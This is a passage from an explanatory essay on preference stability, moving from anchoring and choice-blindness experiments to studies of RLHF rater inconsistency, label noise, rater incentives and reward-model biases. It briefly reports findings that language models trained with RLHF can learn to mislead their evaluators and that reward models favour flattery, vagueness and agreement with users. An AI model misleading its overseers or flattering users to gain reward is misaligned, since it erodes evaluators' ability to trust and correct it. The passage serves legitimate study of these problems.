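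Maniadis and colleagues acknowledge that one small experiment isn't conclusive. They could not compare the two sets of answers directly because the original data from the noise experiment no longer existed. But the replication does show that the size of the effect is far less certain than the keyboard prices suggest.

Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) note in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* that anchors reliably shift estimates of facts, but that studies of willingness to pay had given inconsistent results. A meta-analysis by Maniadis and co-authors combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept and found a moderate overall effect, smaller than in the early studies.

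The reviews differ on whether real payment reduces anchoring. Maniadis found no clear difference. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, by Dan Schley and Evan Weingarten, covers 2,601 estimates from many kinds of judgments. It reports a large average effect, but smaller or no effects when participants had incentives or when the anchor was a random number. But studies with incentives may differ from other studies in many other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* avoided that problem by varying the conditions experimentally among 1,968 people, and found that incentives made little or no difference.

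Random numbers probably change how much people pay in real purchases by much less than a factor of three. But even a moderate effect is a problem for the idea that people look up a value they already have, because a social security number is unrelated to how much anyone will enjoy a keyboard.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Coherent arbitrariness could also explain why survey answers often change little with the amount of a good on offer. In the best-known example, an Exxon-funded study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to prevent migratory birds from dying in ponds of waste oil, and varied the number of birds between groups.

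| Birds saved | Average willingness to pay | Per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

Multiplying the number of birds by a hundred raised the average payment by 10%. If people were valuing birds, diminishing returns could explain part of why the increase was so small, but hardly all of it. They may instead have been paying to support a good cause. This resembles the lake example in which saying yes was worth an amount g to the respondent whatever the town did, since the number of birds wouldn't change g.

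The problem is milder with ordinary goods. Ariely and colleagues describe a study by Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff in which people priced small and large quantities of toilet paper, applesauce and tuna. The price difference was 2.5 times as large when the same person priced both quantities as when separate groups priced one each. People who see both quantities know that the larger one should cost more, while people who see only one have to decide on a reasonable price without that comparison.

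*Testing the cognitive burden of two choice modeling valuation variants* (Mahieu, Riera and Brey, 2010) reports a similar pattern for rating scales. Its 354 respondents ranked options in one task and sorted them into groups in another, and rated the difficulty of each task from 1 to 7. Individuals rated ranking about a quarter of a point harder than sorting, whichever they did first. But the first ratings alone showed no difference between people who ranked first and people who sorted first. The researchers took this as evidence that people use the scale arbitrarily at first and consistently afterwards. This evidence is weak, because the comparison between the two sets of people was so imprecise that it could easily have missed a quarter-point difference.

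A 2012 exchange between Jerry Hausman and Richard Carson in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* centred on the birds. Hausman, an economist who had criticised contingent valuation since the *Exxon Valdez* case, argued that respondents had no stable preferences about such goods and made up their answers during the survey. He also pointed to hypothetical bias and the large gap between what people would pay for a good and what they would accept to give it up. He thought governments would do better to rely on expert judgment than on such surveys.

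Carson replied that the bird study was a poor survey rather than a typical one. It had told people that the three numbers were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so the programmes would have sounded much alike to anyone thinking in percentages. In a 1997 review, Carson had counted 35 comparisons in which separate groups heard different quantities, and in 31 of them people offered significantly more for the larger quantity. He also argued that a government that ignores surveys may in effect value wildlife at zero.

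Hausman thought that checking only whether people would pay more for a larger benefit was too easy a test. He wanted their answers to add up. Suppose one group would pay $40 to save 1,000 birds. A second group, told to imagine it has already paid for those birds, would pay $30 to save 1,000 more. A third group, asked about all 2,000 at once, should then offer about $70. An offer of $45 would pass the easier test because it is more than $40, but it would be $25 too low. Diminishing returns can't explain the shortfall because the second group's $30 already allows for them.

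Carson has the stronger case on whether survey respondents always ignore quantity, since most of the comparisons he counted showed that they don't. Hausman's test is more relevant to a court that has to award damages, because it tests how much answers change with quantity and not just the direction of the change. Few surveys had included the questions it requires. Even answers that pass the test might be partly arbitrary. In the noise experiments, people's demands rose sensibly with the length of the sound, but the overall level of those demands depended on an unrelated number.

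### Explaining a choice that someone else made

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. In 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

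Participants noticed the switch immediately only about 13% of the time. The figure was no higher than 26% even when it included those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. The others usually explained why they had chosen the face in front of them, sometimes by mentioning features that the face they had actually chosen lacked. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had chosen wore none. Johansson and Hall call this failure to notice the switch "choice blindness".

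They later set up a tasting stall in a supermarket, where shoppers chose between two jams or two teas and then tried their choice again. The researchers had secretly switched the contents, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, no more than half of shoppers noticed. In a 2012 study, the researchers altered people's written answers about moral principles, and 69% of participants accepted at least one of two reversed statements as their own. Many then argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

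These experiments are better evidence about explanations than about preferences. A shopper may have preferred the cinnamon-apple jam and then lost track of which one she had chosen, or she may have been too polite to accuse anyone of a trick. But the experiments do undermine the idea that a fluent explanation shows that a person had a firm reason for choosing. Researchers have since looked for choice blindness among people who rate AI outputs.

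In a 2014 study by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, participants chose between pairs of faces and were then led to believe they had chosen the face they rejected. When they saw the same pairs again, they were more likely to choose that face. This fits the idea that people learn what they like partly from what they think they have done.

### Whether practice uncovers a preference or creates one

Charles Plott, Grether's co-author, offered economists a way to accept many of these results without giving up the assumption that preferences are stable. His discovered preference hypothesis, published in 1996, holds that people have consistent preferences but must find out what they are. Their first answers in an unfamiliar situation may be impulsive or confused. With practice, incentives and feedback, they come to understand the choices and what they want, and their behaviour becomes stable. If he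 is right, studies that ask people an unfamiliar question only once record their answers when those answers are least likely to reflect their preferences.

Some of the best support comes from experiments on preference reversals themselves. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu made the kind of trades that Lichtenstein and Slovic had only described, so inconsistent participants lost money. Reversals became much rarer after a few trades. In 1996 James Cox and Grether reported that after five rounds of a market auction, people's bids mostly agreed with their choices. The bitter-drink experiment also fits, because the gap between what people would pay and what they would accept closed over repeated auctions.

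John List, who took part in the Bologna replication, studied people who had years of practice. Many experiments had found an endowment effect, in which people value an object more once they own it. In a study published in 2003, List gave people at a sports card show one of two collectibles at random and offered to swap it for the other. One was the Cal Ripken ticket stub that Carson and colleagues later used in their votes. Since chance decided who had which item, about half should have wanted to swap.

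About 45% of professional dealers swapped, compared with 23% of ordinary visitors. Among the visitors, frequent traders swapped about as often as dealers, while only about 7% of the less experienced swapped. In a 2004 study, dealers again showed little reluctance to swap when the goods were mugs and chocolate bars, so their experience had carried over to goods they did not normally trade.

People who were never reluctant to swap might be more likely to become traders. List addressed this in 2011 by giving trading experience to people chosen at random, and found that the experience itself reduced the endowment effect. This is strong evidence that practice can remove an inconsistency, and a serious objection to treating a novice's single answer as proof that people have no preferences.

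But people can become consistent without discovering a value they already had. If each person had a true price for the annoying noise, practice should have brought the prices of the low-anchor and high-anchor groups together. In Ariely and colleagues' auction, people's prices instead moved closer to those of the rest of their own group. Similarly, the student with the two bets could become consistent by either lowering his price for the long shot or changing his choice, and the threat of losing 150 points gives him no reason to prefer one over the other. It would be much better evidence of discovery if practice led people with different starting points to the same value.

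Practice also needs feedback, which a trader gets every weekend. Someone who votes on a programme to protect birds may face the question only once, and will never experience both outcomes to compare them. So Plott's hypothesis may be right for collectibles but of little help with questions about oil spills.

In 1999, John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade argued that if researchers can't avoid influencing how people form a preference, they should at least help them do it well. They proposed a "building code", by analogy with rules that leave the design of a house to the architect but can prevent one that will fall down. Under this code, researchers should have people consider their objectives and a wide enough set of options, work through the trade-offs explicitly, and answer in more than one way. They should then show people any conflict between their answers and let them resolve it.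 This takes time, so a survey might need to spend more on each respondent and question fewer of them.

For the student with two bets, Payne and colleagues' approach would mean asking for a choice and a price, pointing out the conflict, and asking which answer he would stand by after thinking about the odds. Lichtenstein and Slovic did much of this in their interviews, and nine of the 11 students changed an answer. However, the interviewer's help also influences the answers, and some of those students may have changed their minds because an experimenter kept pressing them. The approach gives a better reason to trust the resulting preference, but a different careful interview might have led to a different one.

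### Errors that stakes can correct

These findings affect what researchers can expect from a real payment. In the earlier Becker, DeGroot and Marschak example, a buyer who knows what the mug is worth to her but carelessly bids $3 too much loses 30 cents on average. If all the amounts were 100 times larger, she would lose $30 on average and have good reason to take more care. A real payment can also stop people from strategically naming a false figure, if the payment rule rewards honesty.

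Another buyer knows only that she would gladly pay $5 for the mug and would refuse to pay $12. Whether she bids $6 or $11 matters only if the price falls between those bids, and at those prices she doesn't know whether buying the mug would leave her better off. Higher stakes might make her think harder, and she might remember that she already owns three mugs. But if nothing comes to mind, no bid in her range is more truthful than another, and the last two digits of her social security number may determine what she bids.

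Real stakes can correct careless or strategic answers, but they can't give people a preference they don't have. Researchers can sometimes tell the two problems apart by varying the stakes and the question together. If the effect of an anchor or a question format disappears when people have to pay, carelessness probably caused it. If the effect remains, as preference reversal did when Grether and Plott paid their participants, asking the question in several ways may reveal more than raising the payment. Similarly, an AI developer who rewards raters for careful work may get fewer careless verdicts, but the reward won't produce a stable verdict from a rater who has no preference between the two answers.

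## How consistent people are when they rate AI outputs

Showing raters the same thing twice is a simple way to test whether their preferences are stable. The usual training data rarely allow this, because a rater seldom sees the same output again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two unusual datasets for cases in which one person had rated the same item more than once or had rated two similar items. They concluded that ratings often do not reflect genuine preferences. Neither their study nor the related experiments on raters varied whether the outputs had consequences for the raters, so this research can't show that a lack of consequences caused any instability they found.

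### The same greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

The first dataset is PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and recorded 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own messages and rated the answers by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants could not see. In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100.

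Ghafouri and colleagues found similar items with a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences about similar things get similar lists. The program then scores how similar two lists are, with 1 as the maximum. The researchers required a similarity score of 0.9 in PRISM and only 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same request twice. They counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if one person's ratings of the two differed by 15 points or more.

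| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% |

In 44 of the PRISM pairs, the same person had given different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same message. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One participant wrote "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four types:

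| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no view | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater misreads the answer or the task | 4 | An answer that only repeats the question | 47, 1 |
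| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | The model agrees with a political opinion | 63, 85 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from research on political surveys. In 1964 Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question months apart, their two answers were often only weakly related. He suspected that many had no opinion and answered anyway.

Ghafouri and colleagues could not observe whether a rater had a view, so they inferred it from the content. If they could think of no reason to prefer one score to another, as with a greeting, they usually called the case a non-attitude. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk in that group. They take this pattern as evidence that the types are meaningful, but some such pattern was almost bound to appear because they had used the content to assign the types.

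The 44 cases also can't show how often people change their scores, because the researchers selected them for their large differences. Kirk and colleagues had looked at a different set of 44 cases in which one participant rated identical answers, without requiring a large difference. The scores differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median difference of 1 point. Scores differed much more between people, by an average of 35.4 points when different people rated the same answer to the same message.

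However, the identical answers in Kirk and colleagues' check usually came from two versions of a model responding to the same message. Participants could compare them on the screen and give them matching scores, which is much easier than remembering a score from an earlier conversation. The check probably understates how much ratings drift over time.

Some of Ghafouri and colleagues' cases may not have been separate occasions either. After the opening message, PRISM participants saw two answers at a time from the same model, and these could be identical. A participant who thought she had to choose the better one might have given identical answers different scores. The matching also ignored the rest of the conversation, but "You're welcome" may deserve a lower score after bad advice than after good advice.

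### Similar wording and different requests

The similarity score only roughly indicates whether two items deserve the same rating. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, a participant might have had a good reason to prefer one answer.

The problem is larger in PluriHarms. Li and colleagues had an AI model write 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two versions of each. Two requests with similar wording may therefore differ in harm by design. The 673 comparisons involve only seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three of those pairs equivalent. In one of the other four, the first request was about how a school records and shares grades, and the second was about what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Their average harm ratings were 28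 and 51, respectively.

The detailed results imply that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons, the rater had given a clearly higher score to the request that the researchers also judged more harmful. If those are not counted as inconsistent, the share falls from 35.7% to about 20%.

A stricter count avoids this problem. In 47 comparisons, people gave scores more than 30 points apart to requests classed as equivalent. In another 31, they rated the less harmful request at least 16 points higher. Together these make up 11.6% of the comparisons. In the most extreme case, one person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. That looks like carelessness or a reaction to the wording, although a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

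Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, compared with 19.9% for all pairs together. The higher figure appears to come from a much larger set of 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. PRISM participants rated up to four answers to each opening message, so most of these pairs are probably different answers to the same message, which people should often score differently.

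### What happens when the inconsistent raters are left out

The researchers report that leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. For this analysis, they used a different measure of consistency. They grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much a person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of requests. A person counted as consistent if the ratio of within-theme variation to random-set variation was low.

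Suppose five requests on one theme range from harmless to dangerous. One rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, while another scores all five 90. If both use the whole scale elsewhere, the first rater looks inconsistent by this ratio and the second looks perfectly consistent, although the first has paid more attention to the differences between the requests. A filter based on the ratio may remove careful raters along with careless ones.

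The more consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards leniency among the less consistent raters. Another possible explanation is that some raters give a high score to anything on an alarming theme, which would make them look both strict and consistent.

The researchers tested how the choice of raters affects labels by simulating panels of five and calling a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels drawn from the consistent half of raters gave a different label from panels drawn from all raters for 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%. Panels drawn from the inconsistent half did so for 11 requests. The headline figure of 18.6% seems to add the two together, but a developer who filtered raters would keep only the consistent half.

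Labels in this dataset were also unusually easy to flip because Li and colleagues wanted borderline cases. They aimed to take 64% of the requests from the three middle levels of harm, where one or two votes can decide the majority. Flipping a label doesn't necessarily correct it, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would improve a trained model.

### Explaining an answer they had rejected

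Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested raters with a trick from the choice blindness experiments with faces and jams. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. On some trials, they then saw their chosen answer again and explained the choice. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that identified it as their choice.

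Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. That participant then praised the substitute, which said that Lucifer was a planet, for its specific and accurate information.

Wu also had AI models work out which answer each explanation was about, and then checked their classifications.

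| Explanation | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Matched the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matched the substituted answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

In more than a third of the trials, people gave reasons that fitted their original choice, even though a different answer was on the screen. They still remembered something about the first answer, so missing the swap does not show that their choice did not reflect a real preference. In 21% of trials, people took their reasons from the answer they had rejected. Like the shoppers tasting jam, they may have lost track of which one they had chosen, especially as they could no longer see the two answers side by side.

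The swap came after people had chosen, so it could not affect the choice that a developer would have recorded. Someone who missed all four swaps might still choose the same answers every time they were shown the same pairs. Wu did not test this but lists it among the next steps.

Participants' frequent disagreement with earlier raters is better evidence of weak signals in preference data. The study used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic that already included a human verdict on each pair. Participants agreed with those verdicts only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would have produced 50%. If each pair has a better answer, and the old and new raters are equally good at finding it and make independent errors, 56% agreement means that each picks the better answer about two times in three. The disagreement could also reflect real differences in taste.

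### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

Wu next tested how much such errors affect training. Wu randomly reversed between 0% and 50% of the verdicts in 160,800 comparisons from the Anthropic dataset, then used the comparisons to train two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Wu measured how much higher, on average, each model scored the answer people preferred. This difference fell by half when about 16% of the verdicts were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

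Pairwise accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, showed little of the damage from reversed labels. It is the share of new comparisons in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains why the two measures behave so differently. Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and a random share *c* of all verdicts is then reversed. The share of recorded verdicts for A becomes 0.9 × (1 − *c*) + 0.1 × *c*, which the formula converts into A's lead in score over B.

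| Verdicts reversed | Recorded verdicts for A | Lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Reversing 20% of the verdicts halves A's lead, but A stays ahead until half of them are wrong. Pairwise accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead, so with enough data the reversals would not change it. With limited data, small leads are easier to lose by chance, which helps explain the modest falls in accuracy Wu found.

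A smaller lead can still make a model worse. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and selected the answer that each reward model scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the selected answers improved on a random pick, and at 50% there was no improvement. Yet every reward model's own scores kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen progress. However, the reward model used for the final scoring was also trained on raters' labels, so the test can't show what users would have preferred.

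Raters would have to guess often to reach these thresholds. A rater who picks at random because they have no preference will still choose the better answer about half the time, so raters would reverse 16% to 33% of the labels only if they guessed on roughly a third to two-thirds of all pairs. But any new errors would add to those already in the Anthropic dataset, which both reward models were trained on.

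Which labels are wrong also matters. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest leads left most of it intact. Wu argues that judgments are also least stable on close pairs. The evidence comes from AI judges, which were more likely to accept a false statement about their choice when their preference had been weak. Wu also reversed every label in the close group, whereas human raters who wavered would still get about half of them right.

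### Raters who are consistent and wrong

Raters can be consistent and still reward the wrong thing. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of people to check 900 texts for ten kinds of error and another group to rate the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5. The texts included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors and misreporting information from the request lowered it much less. Finding a false statement takes raters more work than noticing a refusal.

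In a second experiment, the researchers told language models to sound either authoritative or unsure. They checked 300 answers for each kind of error themselves and compared their results with the crowd's. The crowd missed some factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. Assertive answers also got higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68), though this may be because better answers sound more confident.

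The researchers acknowledge that they were not impartial judges, so this is a limited comparison of experts and crowds. It supports the earlier worry about confident tone, but they did not test whether people who had to act on the answers would have checked the facts more carefully.

Later work has found other features that sway raters. In PRISM, responses scored about 3 points higher for each extra 100 characters, about 7 points higher if they included a list, and about 9 points lower if they were refusals. Together with a few similar features, these explained only about 6% of the variation in scores. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that raters tended to prefer answers that agreed with a user's views. Wen and colleagues (2025) reported that language models can learn through RLHF to mislead the people who evaluate them.

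*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long periods of stressful work could also change which answers raters favour. Suppose 40% of calm raters and 70% of strained ones prefer a warm, validating answer to a more measured one. If half the raters are strained, the warm answer wins 55% of the ratings, even though most calm raters prefer the measured one. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not correct this.

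This hypothesis is untested, and the paper offers predictions and a plan for checking them. Most public evidence of strain is about workers who label harmful content. Much less is known about workers who compare ordinary answers, and some people may do both jobs.

### When the errors cancel out

Defenders of current practice reply that random errors cancel out when a developer combines enough ratings. If each rater picks the better answer two times in three, a majority of five raters picks it 79% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 96% of the time. A reward model can also average over many similar comparisons, even if only one person judged each.

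In the PluriHarms data, averaging across raters cancelled out individual inconsistencies for one pair of prompts but may not have done so for another. The first pair asked, in different words, how to find weaknesses in an app by taking it apart. More than a fifth of raters gave the two questions scores over 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48 and 49 because the individual differences went in both directions. The two reactor requests averaged 80 and 65. If they really were equivalent, the wording shifted scores in one direction, and adding raters would only measure that shift more precisely.

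Random verdicts from raters with no preference may be harmless. If raters split evenly between two polite greetings, the reward model learns to score them equally, and the developer loses only the money spent on the ratings. Raters without a preference cause a problem when they follow a rule of thumb, such as choosing the longer answer, because the reward model then learns that rule.

A second reply is that many comparisons are easy. Hosking and colleagues sometimes included an answer that belonged to a different request, and raters scored it lower than the other answer more than 97% of the time. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), new raters scored answers from PRISM and agreed with one another more when AI ratings of the two answers were far apart. Their average score for written answers was also within half a point of the average from the people who had the conversations, although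 two groups with similar averages can still disagree about individual answers.

This defence works for separating a good answer from a bad one, but it is weaker when a developer wants to know which of two answers from the same capable model is slightly better. Kirk and colleagues found that two answers from the same model were more alike, and received closer scores, than answers from different models. Judging tone or values, for which developers still rely on people, is also harder than spotting an answer to the wrong request.

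Developers can also use a statistical model that allows for errors. If they know that a share *c* of verdicts is reversed at random, they can recover the true share *p* from the recorded share *q*:

p = (q − c) / (1 − 2c)

If 74% of verdicts favor A and raters reverse 20% of their verdicts by mistake, the true share of people who prefer A is (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 90%. But the same 74% could come from a population in which 26% of people prefer B and nobody makes a mistake. A single verdict from each person can't distinguish the two cases, so the correction is only as accurate as the developer's estimate of the error rate. More elaborate models give each rater or each item its own error rate.

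Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are useful, and that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. They object that one error rate can't describe both a person who has no view and a person whose view depends on the wording. Only the second person's answers give any information about values, and only if the wording stays fixed. A richer model could in principle treat the two cases differently, but it would need data that distinguish them.

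Repeating questions would supply some of those data. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They also suggest rewording an item and giving it to some of the same raters on a different day, to detect preferences that depend on the wording. Neither check would detect a consistent bias, such as a rater always trusting a confident tone.

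## What it means that raters do not live with the outputs they choose

A rater may trust a confident tone because believing a wrong answer does her no harm. She is not choosing an answer for herself, but her verdict is not purely hypothetical either. Unlike a survey respondent's imagined purchase of a mug, it can affect her pay, and it helps shape a product that other people will use.

### What a rater stands to gain or lose

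When a rater earns a fixed amount per comparison, checking facts lowers her hourly earnings. Suppose she gets 60 cents per comparison. If she only reads the two answers, a comparison takes two minutes and she earns $18 an hour. If she also looks up the claims, it takes six minutes and she earns $6 an hour. Hourly pay removes this penalty, unless the employer also counts how many comparisons she finishes.

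Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, treat the problem as one between an employer and a worker whose effort the employer can't see. In their scheme, every rater gets a base payment, and those who do well enough on a set of golden questions also get a bonus. Golden questions look like ordinary comparisons, but the employer already knows the answers.

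If the company adds golden questions but keeps the pass mark fixed, a diligent rater becomes almost certain to pass. She can then work less and still expect the bonus, so her effort falls towards the level needed to pass. Adding questions therefore helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest. If Liu and colleagues' formula holds for small numbers, going from 25 golden questions to 100 cuts the variance in whether a rater passes by a little more than half.

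Golden questions also need clear answers, because on a close call a rater who disagrees with the company may have thought harder than one who agrees. The bonus therefore rewards care on easy comparisons, although developers also need it on hard ones. In an experiment with 90 people, golden questions that resembled ordinary comparisons identified accurate raters better than questions that explicitly told raters what to do, such as select the first option. The result does not show whether a bonus makes raters more careful.

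Checks can also change the question a rater answers, from which output is better to which one the company will have labeled as better. In the lake example, a respondent's gain from saying yes was p × (U₁ − U₀) + g, where p was the chance that her answer decided the outcome and g was what saying yes was worth to her whatever the town did. For a rater, g is mostly pay. Suppose she thinks answer B would serve users better but expects the company's label to be A. If she would pay $5 for the better model and her vote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing it about, voting for B is worth a twentieth of a cent to her. If one comparison in 20 is a check and failing it costs her $2, voting for A is worth 10 cents, or 200 times as much.

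### Whether a stake would help depends on the rater's job

That may be what the company wants. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about something the designers don't know, or exercise authority over how the model should behave.

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model for which it used RLHF, it used raters to extend its own judgment. Its researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They tested how often applicants agreed with them, and generally turned away those who agreed less than 75% of the time. A personal stake in the answer would make raters worse at this job, because a rater who had to live with a chatty assistant would choose by her own taste instead of predicting the company's. Paying raters to match the company's labels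 therefore makes sense. But the designers who write those labels usually don't follow the medical or financial advice they judge either, so their judgments may suffer from hypothetical bias, and an accurate rater will reproduce any such bias.

Raters who judge facts need knowledge and care. Having a stake in the outcome doesn't change whether a dose of medicine is safe, so it can help only by making the rater check more thoroughly. A cash bonus for accuracy might do the same more cheaply.

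Lack of effort may not be the main obstacle, though. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. As the pool of raters gained practice, their accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On a harder set, showing them search results and relevant quotations raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. These raters, like the people who tried the reasoning problems in Nairobi, may have needed more than a reason to try harder.

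Raters can provide evidence about preferences, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. If a rater is only predicting how others would react, it doesn't matter that she has no stake in the output. Hypothetical bias is most directly a problem when the developer treats her as one member of a sample, because her own reaction is then the evidence, and the developer needs to know whether she would react the same way if she were a user.

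Giving raters a stake in the outputs they choose can also reveal the wrong person's preference. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine two diners, Nate and Kate, who agree on how good two restaurants are and on the chance of getting a table. Nate will risk a wasted trip to the better restaurant, while Kate prefers a guaranteed table at the other. If Kate rated AI booking assistants and had to eat wherever her favourite sent her, she would honestly choose the cautious assistant, which would suit her but not Nate.

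The argument for giving raters a stake is strongest when they exercise authority. Coyne compares such raters to a small legislature, whose members have a say because they represent the public rather than because they know more than the designers. They resemble the residents who voted on the lake tax. According to the theory of consequential surveys, they should believe their votes count and care about the result, and people who will use the model have a reason to care.

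But people who care about the result may also misreport their preferences to influence it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning* that standard RLHF in effect combines differing preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another. Suppose three raters rank answer B first, A second and C last, while two others rank A first, B second and C last. B has 8 points, A has 7 and C has none. If the two who prefer A falsely rank B last, B falls to 6 points and A wins with 7. A rater who didn't care which answer won would have no reason to do this.

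Developers rarely tell raters whether to apply company policy, their own standards or those of the public. OpenAI asked its raters to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but did not specify whose standards to use. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, wrote in 2022 that they mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not screen them for agreement. Coyne suggests that unclear instructions may partly explain why raters agree so little. A developer can also undermine its aim if it chooses raters to represent the public and then drops those who disagree with its staff.

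### How a missing cost can reverse a comparison

An invented example shows when the lack of a stake would matter for training. Two answers explain how to treat a stain on a wool coat. Answer A sounds sure of itself but recommends a product that damages wool. Answer B sounds hesitant and is right. On a scale from 0 to 4, A scores 3 for confident tone and 1 for accuracy, and B scores 1 for tone and 3 for accuracy. A rater's overall score for an answer is

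score = (weight on tone × tone) + (weight on accuracy × accuracy)

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the two scores into the chance that she prefers B.

| Rater | Weight on tone | Weight on accuracy | Score of A | Score of B | Chance she prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the coat | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 73% |
| Adds 10 to every score | 0.5 | 1 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 73% |
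| Pays half as much attention to everything | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 62% |
| Pays less attention to accuracy only | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 38% |

If the rater overrates both answers by the same amount, her choice stays the same. If she is careless in general, her verdicts move closer to an even split, but B stays ahead, and with enough verdicts the reward model will still learn to score it higher. The result reverses only when she cares less about accuracy while still responding to tone. In this example, that happens once her weight on accuracy falls below her weight on tone, which is 0.5.

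This is an interactive hypothetical bias, because the missing stake changes the effect of accuracy on her choice. Such a bias is plausible because a reader notices tone without trying, whereas checking a claim takes time that the owner of the coat has a reason to spend. But Liu and colleagues model an uncommitted rater as either someone who sometimes guesses or someone whose score differences all shrink by the same proportion. Both models allow for the third row of the table and rule out the fourth. A developer who relied on either model would collect more verdicts and become more certain that A was better.

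The example shows what could happen but not how often it does. If raters give accuracy 80% of the weight that users would, B still wins comfortably. Only an experiment could measure how much less weight raters give it.

### How reward models can enlarge a small tilt

Even a slight bias in raters' verdicts can greatly affect the finished model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features that might sway reward models: length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to strengthen that feature while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models scored both versions.

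The reward models disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of the pairs. On average, the features had a slightly negative correlation with the human verdicts (−0.12) but a clearly positive one with the verdicts of a strong reward model (+0.36).

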